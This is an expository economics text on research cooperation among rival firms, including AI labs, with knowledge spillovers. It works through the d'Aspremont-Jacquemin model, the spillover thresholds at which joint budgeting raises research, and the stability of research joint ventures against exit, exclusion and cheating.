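# Stability of cooperative research among AI labs with knowledge spillovers

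## What are knowledge spillovers, and why would rivals do research together?

Firms that compete for the same customers sometimes agree to do research together. Economists study whether these agreements lead to more research or less, and whether they last. The answers depend largely on knowledge spillovers, which are the benefits of one firm's research that reach another firm without payment. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, also compete for customers, yet each could gain from the others' work on making these systems safe.

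Economists usually write the spillover as β, a number between 0 and 1. At 0 a rival gets nothing from a firm's research, and at 1 it gets as much as the firm itself. If a firm's research cuts its unit cost by 6 dollars and β is 0.5, its rival's unit cost falls by 3 dollars even though the rival did no research.

### How knowledge gets out

Knowledge reaches rivals when researchers publish papers, give talks or change employers. Rivals also imitate products or reverse engineer them, which means taking them apart to learn how they work. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked research executives in 130 lines of business to rate how well different ways of learning about a competitor's technology worked, on a scale from 1 to 7. For new products, reverse engineering scored 4.83, hiring the innovator's research staff 4.08, publications and technical meetings 4.07, patent documents 4.01, and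 conversation with the innovator's employees 3.64, the lowest score. Licensing scored 4.62, but it is not a spillover because the licensee pays. The rival's own independent research scored highest, at 5.00.

That top score suggests that a firm may need to do its own research before it can use another firm's findings, so knowledge may not simply leak. Copying also costs money. The most common estimate in the survey was that duplicating a major unpatented product would cost 51 to 75 percent of what the innovator had spent and take one to three years. For a typical unpatented product, the most common estimate was 26 to 50 percent and six months to a year. These are executives' opinions from the 1980s and give no direct value for β, but they suggest that β combines a cost and a delay in one number, and that β = 1 is an extreme case.

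### Help and harm to a rival

A firm's research helps its rival, which learns from it, but also hurts the rival by giving the firm lower costs or a better product. Working out which effect is larger requires a model of how the firms compete. Most of the literature uses Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities at the same time and the total determines the market price.

Two firms, A and B, sell the same good. The price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units they sell, and each unit costs $40 to make. If B makes 20 units, A earns the most by also making 20. The price is then $60 and A earns $400, compared with $399 if it made 19 or 21 units. The same is true for B, so neither firm can do better by changing only its own quantity. Economists call such a set of choices a Nash equilibrium. It isn't always the best outcome for the firms. If each made only 15 units, each would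 earn $450, but then either could earn more by producing more.

Suppose A runs a research project that cuts its unit cost from 40 to 34. B's unit cost also falls, by 6β. Before subtracting the cost of the research, the new equilibrium depends on β as follows.

| Spillover (β) | B's unit cost | Units made by A and by B | A's profit | B's profit | Rise in combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
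| 0 | 40 | 24 and 18 | 576 | 324 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 37 | 23 and 20 | 529 | 400 | 129 |
| 1 | 34 | 22 and 22 | 484 | 484 | 168 |

With no spillover, A's research costs B 76 in lost profit. At one half the help and the harm cancel, and B earns the same 400 as before. Above one half B is glad of A's research. (The balance falls exactly at one half because there are two firms, identical goods and a straight-line demand curve.)

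Research comes before production, so this is a two-stage game, which economists solve backward. A first works out what it would earn in the product market with and without the project, then decides whether the difference justifies the expense. If the project costs 150, A goes ahead when β is 0, because it would earn an extra 176. It drops the project when β is 0.5 or 1, because it would earn only an extra 129 or 84.

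A ignores B's profit when deciding whether to run the project. At full spillover, neither firm runs it, even though it costs 150 and would raise their combined profit by 168 before that cost. At zero spillover, A runs it even though this leaves the two firms worse off together. A spends 150 to raise their combined profit by only 100 before that cost, because 76 of its own gain comes out of B's earnings.

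According to Katz and Ordover (1990), in *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, firms that choose research spending together spend more than they would separately if one firm's research raises the others' profits, and less if it lowers them. In their patent race example, α is the loser's change in profit divided by the winner's, and γ is the effect of a firm's extra effort on its rival's chance of winning, relative to the effect on its own chance. With two firms, deciding together strengthens the incentive to do research when α + γ is above zero. Strong patents and close rivalry tend to make both numbers negative. Leaks during the race raise γ, because a rival can learn how to complete a stage by watching another firm complete it, and leaks after the race raise α, because the loser can use the winner's invention.

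Evidence from US companies suggests that the helpful effect is larger on average. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated the two effects by measuring how close firms were in technology and, separately, in their product markets. The gains from learning exceeded the losses of business by enough that the gross return to society from research was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it. But this is an average over many pairs of firms, and many firms that use similar technology sell to different customers. The result may not hold for a handful of companies that are close in both technology and product markets.

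### Choosing budgets together and sharing results

Rivals therefore have a reason to make an agreement before the research starts. They could instead license the results afterwards, but information is hard to sell. Katz and Ordover note that a buyer can hardly judge its value without seeing it, and that once the buyer has seen it, the seller cannot easily take it back.

Firms can agree in advance to budget jointly, to share results, or to do both. Under joint budgeting, they choose research spending together to maximise their joint profit, but still compete in the product market. Under result sharing, they give each other their research results, which raises the spillover between them to 1. The literature was slow to distinguish the two commitments. *Strategic R&D Cooperatives* (Hinloopen, 1998) sets out the terms that eventually became standard: an "R&D cartel" budgets jointly without sharing,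 a "research joint venture" shares without budgeting jointly, and an "RJV cartel" does both. In the chapters that follow, a research joint venture means any agreement among rivals to share results, with or without joint budgeting.

The difference is large even in the small example. Start from zero spillover, so that nothing reaches B unless A hands it over.

| Agreement | Does the project go ahead? | Combined profit after research costs | Price to customers |
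|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes: A gains 176 | 750 | 58 |
| Joint budgeting only | No: the pair would gain 100 | 800 | 60 |
| Result sharing only | No: A would gain 84 | 800 | 60 |
| Both | Yes: the pair gains 168 | 818 | 56 |

If the firms only share results, A drops the project because it would pay the full cost and keep no advantage. If they only set budgets jointly, they drop it because they stop funding research that mainly takes business from each other. If they do both, the project goes ahead, with higher profits and a lower price than in any other row.

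The example uses one project with convenient numbers, but general models give a similar ranking. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, found that firms that share results but set their budgets separately make less technological progress and charge higher prices than firms that do their research independently. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, start from earlier results showing that profits are higher when all firms in an industry both share results fully and coordinate their spending than when they do only one of these or neither.

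Hinloopen lists other reasons to cooperate that the example leaves out: firms can avoid duplicating work, fund projects too large for one firm, and spread risk. He also warns that rivals who meet legally to discuss research can use the meetings to fix prices, and that a research group can set standards that keep newcomers out. Firms can also use an agreement to do less research. Katz and Ordover point out that if the members' aim were to slow technological progress, they would want the broadest membership they could get. Broad membership therefore doesn't show by itself that an agreement is beneficial.

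### Full cooperation and how it breaks down

Full cooperation, the last row of the table, means that every firm in the industry joins, sets its research budget jointly with the others and shares all its results. The table doesn't show how difficult it can be to agree on who pays. Without an agreement, A earns 426 after research costs and B earns 324. If they cooperate and split the research cost of 150 evenly, each earns 409, which leaves A worse off than without an agreement. A will sign only if B pays at least 92 of the 150. If B pays 100, A earns 434 and B earns 384, so both gain. Even then, the agreement can fail if firms leave, exclude others or cheat.

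Exit is when a member leaves the agreement but still benefits from the results that leak out. Whether leaving is profitable depends on what the other members do next. In a version of the example where three quarters of A's results reach B with or without an agreement, neither firm would do the research alone. If they do it together and split the cost evenly, each ends up with 409. If B left and A continued, B would earn 441 and pay none of the cost. But A would stop, because alone it would gain only about 106 from a project costing 150. B would then be left with 400, so it stays. In a group of five or ten, the remaining members may well continue without the one that leaves, which gives each member a real incentive to leave.

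Exclusion happens when members keep a firm out because they earn more without it. Suppose we add a third firm, C, with the same starting cost of 40, and nothing leaks to outsiders. If all three share the results and split the bill evenly, each earns about 222. If A and B shut C out, they earn 249 each and C earns 144. C could offer to pay 104 of the 150 bill to join. A and B would then be no worse off than if they shut C out, and C would earn more than 144. But if the agreement required equal shares, A and B would keep C out.

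Cheating is when a member stays in but spends less or discloses less than agreed. In the two-firm contract where B pays 100, if A takes the money and hands over only half of what it has learned, A earns 479 instead of 434. B earns 300, less than it would have earned with no agreement. B may also find it hard to prove that A cheated, since withheld knowledge leaves few traces. *Information Sharing and the Stability of Cooperation in Research Joint Ventures* (Atallah, 2000) cites a report that some firms were reluctant to send their best researchers to a joint venture, a form of holding back that is hard to catch with a contract clause.

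Safety research at an AI lab is work meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, training methods that make a model follow its developers' intentions, and monitoring that catches the model when it does not. A lab can publish this work, share it privately with other labs, or keep it. Its choice resembles A's, because the lab has paid for work that others would learn from, and sharing a safety method that also makes products more reliable would strengthen its competitors. The same incentive affects corporate research in general. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, followed 800,000 company publications from 1980 to 2015 and found that firms produce more research when their own inventions use it and less when rivals' inventions do. Their data do not separate out safety research,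 which labs may have a further reason to share, since an accident at one lab could hurt all of them.

### From Spence to the two-firm model

Hinloopen traces the dilemma behind this literature to Kenneth Arrow, who observed in 1962 that society wants new knowledge to spread as widely as possible, while the firms that produce it need to keep it from spreading. Michael Spence's 1984 paper on cost reduction and competition helped make the dilemma something economists could calculate. Spence separated an incentive effect of spillovers (firms invest less when rivals benefit) from an efficiency effect (the industry gets more out of each dollar of research). He proposed a subsidy, which he found could work well where spillovers are high.

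*An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development* (Katz, 1986) studied agreements in which firms settle among themselves how to share costs and results before the research begins. Industry-wide agreements tended to benefit society when competition in the product market was weak, when knowledge would have leaked anyway, when extensive sharing was technically feasible, and when the subject was basic research. The paper also found that agreeing only to license results to each other for free reduces innovation, however many firms take part. That is close to the third row of the table above.

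Two years later d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, reduced the problem to two identical firms, straight-line demand and a single β, which made it simple enough to solve by hand. Most of the dozens of variations that followed kept the assumption that every firm in the industry takes part, and many also kept the two firms. Atallah objected in 2000 that this assumption left the stability of cooperation largely unexamined and fitted the facts badly, because a 1986 review of 27 cooperative research agreements had found none that included an entire industry.

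## At what spillover level does cooperation raise research and profit?

In the two-firm model of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, firms that set their research budgets jointly do more research than firms that set them separately if the spillover level β is above 0.5, and less if it is below. Joint budgeting also raises their profit at every β except 0.5, where it makes no difference. Both results come from the same term in the model's equations.

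### The two-firm model

Firms i and j make the same good. Its price is a − bQ, where Q is their total output. Each firm has a unit cost of A before any research. If firm i does an amount of research xᵢ and firm j does xⱼ, firm i's unit cost becomes

A − xᵢ − βxⱼ

One unit of research lowers the unit cost of the firm that does it by one dollar and its rival's by β dollars. Doing x units of research costs γx²/2 dollars, so a firm must spend four times as much to double the cost reduction from its own research. A larger γ makes research more expensive.

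Take a = 200, A = 100, b = 1 and γ = 4. The price is then 200 minus total output, a unit costs 100 to make, and research costs 2x². If neither firm does research, each makes 33.3 units and earns 1,111.

The firms choose research first and output second, so the solution starts with output. Under Cournot competition, firm i produces

qᵢ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)xᵢ + (2β − 1)xⱼ] / 3b

and earns bqᵢ² before paying for its research. The term that matters is (2β − 1)xⱼ, the effect of the rival's research. When firm i's own unit cost falls by a dollar, its output rises by 2/3b. When its rival's unit cost falls by a dollar, firm i loses sales and its output falls by 1/3b. A unit of research by firm j does both: it takes β off firm i's cost and 1 off firm j's. The net effect on firm i's output is (2β − 1)/3b, which is negative below β = 0.5 and positive above it. In the example, ten units of research by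 firm j cost firm i two units of output when β is 0.2, and give it two extra units when β is 0.8.

Now go back to the research stage. A firm that budgets separately raises its research until the last bit of it adds as much to its own market earnings as it costs. The addition is 2(2 − β)qᵢ/3 and the cost is γxᵢ. Since the firms are identical, both end up at

x (separate) = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

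Firms that budget jointly also count what the research does to the other firm, which is worth 2(2β − 1)q/3. The two effects add up to 2(1 + β)q/3, and the solution becomes

x (joint) = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

Joint budgeting leads to more research exactly when 1 + β is larger than 2 − β, that is, when β is above 0.5. The two formulas give these results in the example.

| Spillover (β) | Research per firm, separate | Research per firm, joint | Profit per firm, separate | Profit per firm, joint |
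|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.50 | 5.88 | 1,093.8 | 1,176.5 |
| 0.2 | 11.36 | 7.25 | 1,176.5 | 1,207.7 |
| 0.5 | 9.52 | 9.52 | 1,269.8 | 1,269.8 |
| 0.8 | 7.58 | 12.20 | 1,320.0 | 1,355.0 |
| 1 | 6.25 | 14.29 | 1,328.1 | 1,428.6 |

A joint budget raises profit at both ends of the table, but for opposite reasons. At β = 0.2 it lets the firms drop research that mainly takes business from each other, and at β = 0.8 it lets them do more of the research that helps both. Hinloopen describes this in terms that Kamien, Muller and Zang introduced. Every firm takes into account a "competitive-advantage externality", which always discourages research because leaked knowledge strengthens the rival. Only firms that cooperate take into account a "combined-profits externality", the effect of one firm's research on everyone's profits, which can be positive or negative.

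At zero spillover, each firm would earn 1,111 if research were impossible, but earns only 1,094 when both do research. If only one firm did research, it would earn 1,429 and the other 816, so each firm earns more by doing research whatever the other does. Buccella, Fanti and Gori (2021), in *The R&D investment decision game with product differentiation*, point out that research in this model is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when there are no spillovers. They credit earlier work with showing that the dilemma disappears once spillovers are large enough. With these numbers, it disappears at about β = 0.04.

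Joint budgeting raises profit only modestly, by about 2.7 percent when β is 0.2 or 0.8 and by less than 8 percent even at the extremes. These figures depend on γ and shouldn't be taken as estimates for any real industry, but in this model the gain always shrinks as β approaches one half.

### More firms, and goods that differ

One might expect the threshold to move as rivals multiply, since each piece of research then hurts or helps more firms. It doesn't. With n firms, a dollar off firm i's own unit cost raises its output by n/(n + 1)b, and a dollar off any one rival's lowers it by 1/(n + 1)b. A unit of firm j's research takes β off firm i's cost, 1 off firm j's, and β off the cost of each of the other n − 2 firms. Apart from the divisor (n + 1)b, the effect on firm i's output is

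nβ − 1 − (n − 2)β = 2β − 1

which is the same factor as before. The size of the change does depend on n. With five firms and the same numbers, joint budgeting at β = 0.2 cuts each firm's research from 6.52 to 2.62, and at β = 0.8 raises it from 2.79 to 7.73. Profit per firm rises by 11 percent in both cases, compared with 2.7 percent for two firms. Larger groups have more to gain from agreeing on research budgets, although they also have more members who might leave.

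Leahy and Neary (1997), in *Public Policy Towards R&D in Oligopolistic Industries*, generalized the spillover threshold to any number of firms, linear or nonlinear demand, and competition in prices or quantities. The threshold lies between 0 and 1 as long as cooperating firms do any research, and equals 0.5 for identical goods, linear demand and Cournot competition. Leahy and Neary attributed the threshold to firms choosing research before output, which lets a firm use research to push its rivals into producing less. If firms chose both at the same time, they would lose this motive, and joint budgeting would increase research at any spillover above zero.

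The threshold also falls when customers see the goods as imperfect substitutes. Buccella and colleagues measure similarity with a number d, which is 1 for identical goods and 0 for goods that do not compete at all. In the two-firm model, the factor 2β − 1 becomes 2β − d, because research that lowers a rival's cost takes away fewer of a firm's own sales when the goods differ. The threshold is therefore d/2, so for two goods with d = 0.5, joint budgeting raises research whenever β is above 0.25. The threshold of one half applies to identical goods, which face the toughest product competition in this family of models.

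### Sharing results without a joint budget

So far the spillover β has stayed the same whether or not the firms cooperate, but sharing results raises it to 1. Here are the four regimes that Kamien, Muller and Zang distinguished, worked out for the example with a starting spillover of 0.2. Total surplus is the two firms' profits plus customers' gain, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they paid.

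| Regime | Research per firm | Total cut in unit cost | Price | Profit per firm | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 11.36 | 13.64 | 124.24 | 1,176.5 | 5,223 |
| Joint budgeting only | 7.25 | 8.70 | 127.54 | 1,207.7 | 5,041 |
| Result sharing only | 6.25 | 12.50 | 125.00 | 1,328.1 | 5,469 |
| Both | 14.29 | 28.57 | 114.29 | 1,428.6 | 6,531 |

Firms that only share results cut their research almost in half. Each firm gets everything the other finds, but its unit cost falls by only 12.5, compared with 13.6 without an agreement. They do less research because sharing lowers the factor 2 − β in the formula for separate research from 1.8 to 1. The factor falls because a firm that hands over all its results keeps no lead over its rival.

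Sharing alone slows technical progress from any starting spillover between 0 and 1, not only from 0.2. When firms budget separately, the total cut in unit cost depends on (2 − β)(1 + β), which is largest at β = 0.5 and equally small at 0 and 1. If the spillover starts at exactly zero, sharing leaves progress unchanged, because each firm does half as much research and learns the other half from its rival.

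Profit nevertheless rises by 152 per firm. Each firm's market earnings fall by 29, but its research spending falls by 180, from 258 to 78. The agreement is profitable mainly because it lets both firms spend less on research, and customers pay a slightly higher price.

If the firms also set their research budget jointly, the same sharing has the opposite effect. Each unit of research now counts at full value for both firms, they do more than twice as much of it, and unit cost falls by 28.57. Kamien and colleagues found that, of all the regimes, this combination gives the highest total surplus under Cournot competition and in most cases under price competition.

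### When society gains

Agreements that raise research do not always bring output closer to what would be best for society. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin compared three cases with one in which a planner chooses research and output to maximise total surplus. In the three cases, firms compete on both research and output, set research budgets jointly but compete on output, or collude on both. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's rankings follow, with their later correction to the low-spillover row.

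| Spillover | Research, from most to least | Output, from most to least |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Planner, full collusion, joint budgeting, separate | Planner, joint budgeting, separate, full collusion |
| 0.4 or below | Planner, separate, full collusion, joint budgeting | Planner, separate, joint budgeting, full collusion |

At high spillovers, firms that collude on both research and sales do the most research of the three groups, because they keep more of what the research earns. They also sell the least. Firms that set their research budgets jointly but compete in the product market sell the most.

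The original 1988 article reversed an inequality and so ranked full collusion above separate research even at low spillovers. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin published an erratum two years later, which states that full collusion produces more research than separate budgets only above β = 0.41. At β = 0.2 in the example, firms that budget separately do 11.36 units of research, firms that collude fully do 8.24, and firms that only budget jointly do 7.25. The correction matters for policy because the misprinted ranking suggested that collusion would increase research even where little knowledge leaks.

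Above the threshold, society's gain from joint budgeting can still fall well short of what a planner would achieve. In the example at β = 0.8, total surplus is 5,510 with separate budgets, 6,015 with joint budgets and 8,403 under the planner, so joint budgeting closes about a sixth of the gap. In simulations with two to ten firms, Leahy and Neary find that joint budgeting leaves society little better off than full collusion would, except where research is ineffective, spillovers are low and there are many firms. They warn that relaxing competition policy could harm society more than the extra research benefits it.

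### Stability and the cost of research

The formulas assume that both firms settle at the same level of research, but Irene Henriques pointed out in 1990 that they may not. Suppose one firm does slightly more research than the formula gives. Below β = 0.5, its rival responds by doing less, which encourages the first firm to do still more. The firms return to the formula's level if these responses shrink each time, but if the responses grow, the firms move further apart and the symmetric solution does not predict what they will do.

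In *R&D Rivalry and Cooperation in Duopoly*, Hanna shows that when b and γ both equal 1, the solution is stable only if β is above 0.177. At zero spillover, a firm in that case cuts its research by four units for each extra unit its rival does. Below β = 0.5, stability generally requires (2 − β)(1 − β) to be smaller than 1.5bγ. The left side can't exceed 2, and the right side is 6 in the example, where bγ = 4, so the example is stable at every spillover. At β = 0.2, a firm in the example cuts its research by only 0.07 units for each extra unit its rival does. Henriques's objection therefore limits the model to research that is expensive enough, but doesn't change the spillover level at which cooperation raises research.

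Amir and Wooders showed in *Cooperation vs. competition in R&D* (1998) that the unstable cases must have two lopsided solutions, in which one firm ends up with lower costs than the other. Total profit in these solutions is sometimes higher than under full cooperation, because full sharing gives both firms the same costs, and an industry with one strong and one weak firm can be closer to a monopoly than an industry with two equals. So the claim that full cooperation is the most profitable regime depends on the firms being alike before and after the research.

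The formula also gives unrealistic results when research is cheap and spillovers are high. In Hanna's figures for full spillover, joint budgeting raises research tenfold and profit from 0.28(a − A)² to (a − A)². With a = 200 and A = 100, that would mean cutting 800 dollars from a unit cost of 100 dollars. This suggests that the formula doesn't hold in this range, so the figures don't measure what cooperation is worth.

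*The gains from cooperative R&D with a concave technology and spillovers* (Lambertini and Rossini, 2004) avoids the problem by letting unit cost approach zero but never reach it. Joint budgeting is again more profitable than separate budgets at every spillover except one half, and it raises total surplus only above one half. The threshold therefore also holds under a different assumption about how research lowers costs. The paper describes the 1988 model as making cooperation profitable only at low spillovers, but the figures for β = 0.8 show that this appears to be a mistake.

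### Do results leak, or does spending?

A harder dispute is whether β is the share of a rival's research results that leaks or the share of its research spending. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, it is the share of results, so if firm j cuts its cost by 10, firm i gets a cut of 10β on top of its own. In the model of Kamien and colleagues, it is the share of spending, so each firm's cost falls as if it had spent its own budget plus β times its rival's. This difference determines whether two labs that share everything are more productive than one.

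Suppose β is 1 and the labs in the example have 200 dollars to spend. One lab spending all of it achieves a cost reduction of 10. Two labs spending 100 each achieve 7.07 apiece, and if their results add up, as in the 1988 model, both get a reduction of 14.14. If their spending adds up instead, both get 10 however they divide the money. *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers* (Amir, 2000) calls the 1988 model "of questionable validity" for large spillovers for this reason. In that model, the two firms together can have increasing returns to research even though each firm alone has diminishing returns. In the example, this happens when β is above 0.414, because each firm then gets a larger reduction from an evenly split budget than a single lab could achieve with all the money.

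The 1988 version is defensible when labs pursue different lines of work and their findings add to one another. It is much harder to defend when the labs would have found the same things, as rivals in one industry often do. Repeating the example from β = 0.2 and changing only what leaks shows how much this difference matters.

| Regime | Cut in unit cost if results leak | Cut in unit cost if spending leaks | Profit per firm if results leak | Profit per firm if spending leaks |
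|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 13.64 | 11.11 | 1,176.5 | 1,166.0 |
| Joint budgeting only | 8.70 | 7.14 | 1,207.7 | 1,190.5 |
| Result sharing only | 12.50 | 5.88 | 1,328.1 | 1,211.1 |
| Both | 28.57 | 12.50 | 1,428.6 | 1,250.0 |

The profits rank in the same order in both versions, and the threshold for joint budgeting is the same, because the comparison is still between 1 + β and 2 − β. But when spending leaks, sharing without a joint budget shrinks the cut in unit cost by nearly half instead of by a twelfth. Full cooperation also adds much less to each firm's profit, 84 over no agreement instead of 252. Lambertini and Rossini treat the two models as interchangeable and cite Amir in support, but Amir concludes that they are fundamentally different. The one-half threshold can be used with some confidence under either assumption, but estimates of how much firms gain by sharing can't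 be unless one knows whether their work overlaps.

Neither version explains where β comes from. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin raised this in the erratum. They expected spillovers to be higher for basic research than for applied development, higher for standardised products, and higher among members of an agreement than among firms outside one. They added that β could vary even within an agreement, and that integrated laboratories, for example, might bring it to 1. Firms can also influence β. In Poyago-Theotoky's *A note on endogenous spillovers in a non-tournament R&D duopoly* (1999), firms that can choose how much to disclose share nothing when they set budgets separately and everything when they set them jointly. This makes it doubtful that rivals would voluntarily share results without a joint budget, however profitable it looks in the tables.

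### Why higher profit does not make an agreement last

Almost by definition, joint budgeting never lowers joint profit. As d'Aspremont and Jacquemin observe in a footnote, cooperating firms could always choose the research levels they would have chosen separately, so whatever they choose instead must be at least as good for the two together. This holds regardless of what either firm would like to do once the other has committed.

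At a spillover level of β = 0.8, each firm earns 1,355 if both do the agreed 12.20 of research, which is 35 more than with separate budgets. A firm that does only 7.78 while its partner keeps to the agreement earns 1,391, a further gain of 36 that lasts until the partner reacts.

Leahy and Neary conclude that governments have little need to encourage joint budgeting, since firms always profit from it. That follows only if the firms can enforce the agreement on each other. Assuming two identical firms also understates the problem, because they have no reason to disagree over shares. With three or more firms, some may still leave or be excluded even if cooperation raises the whole industry's joint profit.

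## When does every firm stay in, and when do members shut others out?

When one firm leaves a research agreement among three or more, the others can continue without it. A member therefore has to compare staying in with being outside a venture that still exists, and the others can consider whether they would do better without that member.

### Tests for exit, exclusion and entry

Suppose an industry has n firms and k of them belong to a research joint venture. Let M(k) be the profit of each member and O(k) the profit of each outsider.

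- Exit pays if O(n − 1) is larger than M(n), so that a firm earns more outside a venture of all the others than inside a venture of everyone.
- Exclusion pays if M(n − 1) is larger than M(n), so that the remaining members earn more once one firm is gone.
- Entry into a smaller venture pays the newcomer if M(k + 1) is larger than O(k), and pays the existing members if M(k + 1) is larger than M(k).

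Full cooperation lasts only if no firm gains by leaving and the other members don't gain by excluding one. For smaller ventures, *Coordination Costs* (Falvey, Poyago-Theotoky and Teerasuwannajak, 2006) combines these tests to define an equilibrium size. Each member must earn more than it would in a venture with one firm fewer or one firm more, and more than it would by dropping out. This assumes that members can refuse newcomers. All of these tests consider changes by one firm at a time, so they can miss cases where several firms would gain by deviating together.

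### The five-firm example

This example uses the model of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin with a − A = 100, b = 1 and γ = 4. The venture's members set their research budgets jointly and share all their research, so the spillover among them is 1. The spillover between a member and an outsider is β in both directions. If all five firms belong, each does 10.64 units of research, makes 25.5 units of the good and earns 425.5. These figures don't depend on β because there are no outsiders.

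Now suppose four firms cooperate and the fifth stands alone. Each member does x units of research and the outsider does y. A member's unit cost falls by 4x + βy and the outsider's by y + 4βx. Under Cournot competition, their outputs are

member: q = [100 + 4(2 − β)x + (2β − 1)y] / 6

outsider: q = [100 + (5 − 4β)y + 4(5β − 4)x] / 6

The last term in the second line is the effect of the venture's research on the outsider. Each unit of a member's research lowers the outsider's cost by β dollars, which raises the outsider's output, but it also lowers each of the four members' costs by a dollar, which reduces the outsider's output. The net effect is proportional to 5β − 4, so the venture's research helps the outsider only if β is above 0.8. With k members the threshold is k/(k + 1), so a larger venture does more harm to the firms it leaves out. The outsider's research helps the members whenever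 β is above one half, as in the two-firm model.

The members choose x to maximise their joint profit, which gives x = (2 − β)/3 times a member's output. The outsider chooses y to maximise its own profit, which gives y = (5 − 4β)/12 times its output. Each firm's profit is its output squared minus twice its research squared. At β = 0.8, the venture's research has no net effect on the outsider, so the equations are easy to solve by hand. The outsider makes 17.45 units, does 2.62 units of research and earns 290.9. Each member makes 24.89 units, does 9.96 units of research and earns 421.4. The same steps give the other rows.

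| Spillover to and from the outsider (β) | Each of the four members | The firm outside | Each firm if nobody cooperates | Test that full cooperation (425.5 each) fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 555.6 | 0 | 317.5 | Exclusion |
| 0.6 | 495.6 | 61.2 | 327.1 | Exclusion |
| 0.7 | 453.8 | 174.9 | 331.7 | Exclusion |
| 0.8 | 421.4 | 290.9 | 331.2 | Neither |
| 0.9 | 394.3 | 391.1 | 325.9 | Neither |
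| 1 | 370.2 | 469.4 | 316.3 | Exit |

Four of the firms gain by excluding the fifth when β is below about 0.79, and a single firm gains by leaving when β is above about 0.94. Cooperation among all five is therefore stable only between those two values, a much narrower range than the one in which it raises profit.

When spillovers are low, the four members gain more from having the excluded firm as a weak competitor than they lose by doing without its research. When β is 0.5 or lower, they drive it out of the market. As β rises, the excluded firm learns more of what the members know and becomes a stronger competitor, so they gain less by excluding it.

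At full spillover, a firm that leaves still receives everything the others discover. It cuts its own research from 10.64 units to 1.82, which saves 220 in research costs. The other four also do less research because they no longer count the benefit to the firm that left. With all five firms doing less, the leaver's total cost reduction falls from 53 to 31, which lowers its market earnings by 176. It ends up about 44 better off.

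The number of firms matters a good deal.

| Firms in the industry | Profit per firm under full cooperation | Exclusion pays below β of about | Exit pays above β of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 869.6 | 0.50 | never |
| 4 | 588.2 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 425.5 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 140.8 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

With three firms, full cooperation holds at any spillover above one half. Even at β = 1, a firm would earn more by staying (869.6) than by leaving (850.5). With four firms, leaving at β = 1 would raise a firm's earnings from 588.2 to 612.5. In larger industries, the range of spillovers at which full cooperation is stable shrinks mostly at the low end, because each firm adds less to the shared research and a venture without that firm is still large enough to harm it seriously.

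These figures are for one set of parameters. Doubling the cost of research, so that γ is 8, moves the five-firm limits only to 0.80 and 0.94, although profits fall by about a fifth. The limits depend much more on the assumptions about what members do and how others react.

### What members agree to do

Stability also depends on which of the three kinds of agreement the firms make. *Research Joint Venture Cartels and Welfare* (De Bondt and Wu, 1997) draws the same distinction. The table compares the three in the five-firm example at β = 0.8. Under joint budgeting alone, members learn no more from one another than outsiders do.

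| What members do | Each firm if all five belong | A firm that leaves | Each of the other four without it | Test that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget jointly and share results | 425.5 | 290.9 | 421.4 | Neither |
| Budget jointly only | 367.9 | 384.0 | 351.1 | Exit |
| Share results only | 316.3 | 290.9 | 331.8 | Exclusion |

Sharing results gives members something to lose by leaving. If the venture only sets budgets, a firm that leaves keeps receiving 80 percent of the others' results and no longer has to do research for their benefit. If the venture also shares results, leaving cuts what the firm receives from 100 percent to 80 percent, and in this example that loss is enough to keep it in.

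Sharing without a joint budget fails instead because a fifth member further weakens each firm's incentive to do research. With no agreement, each of the five would earn 331.2, slightly more than by sharing.

Three agreements with the same firms and spillover can therefore have three different outcomes. More broadly, *Spillovers, Stable R&D Cooperations, and Social Welfare* (Hauenschild and Sander, 2008) finds that the size of a stable group varies significantly with the kind and level of spillovers, the form of the agreement and the definition of stability. Hauenschild and Sander warn that a government trying to correct the size of a venture would need a lot of information and could easily make things worse.

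### What a firm expects after it leaves

The exit test assumes that the other members keep cooperating. A firm that expected otherwise might stay. Here is what such a firm would earn in the five-firm example at β = 1, where the temptation to leave is greatest.

| What the firm does and expects | Its profit |
|---|---|
| It stays | 425.5 |
| It leaves, and the other four keep cooperating | 469.4 |
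| It leaves, one more firm follows, and three keep cooperating | 381.6 |
| It leaves, and the other four stop cooperating | 316.3 |

The outcome in the second row is unstable. Once one firm has left, each of the remaining four earns 370.2 and could earn 381.6 by leaving too. Departures stop when three members remain, because each earns 338.6 and would get only 336.1 by leaving. A firm that foresees the second departure has no reason to make the first. When there are only four firms to begin with, this reasoning doesn't deter the first departure, because the other three each prefer to stay and the firm that left keeps its 612.5.

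In this example, no firm gains by leaving if the remaining members would then all stop cooperating. With five firms, each earns at most about 332 without any agreement, whatever the spillover, compared with 425.5 under full cooperation. Leaving also brings no gain when there are three or four firms.

Game theorists study this question using the core, the set of ways to divide the total gain so that no group of players could do better by breaking away. This definition is incomplete for a market with spillovers, because what a breakaway group earns depends on whether the others stay together. *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (Chan, 2024) describes the usual way to represent this dependence, a "partition function" that gives each group a value for every possible grouping of the other players. To find the core, one still has to choose which grouping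 a departing firm should expect.

Chander (2010), in *Cores of games with positive externalities*, proposes that a breakaway group should expect the remaining firms to act separately, each in its own interest, with any harm to the group incidental. He calls the result the γ-core (γ here does not refer to the cost of research). Older definitions assumed that the others would do whatever hurt the group most, which made almost any division stable. With two firms, they allowed every division of the maximum joint profit that left neither firm with a loss.

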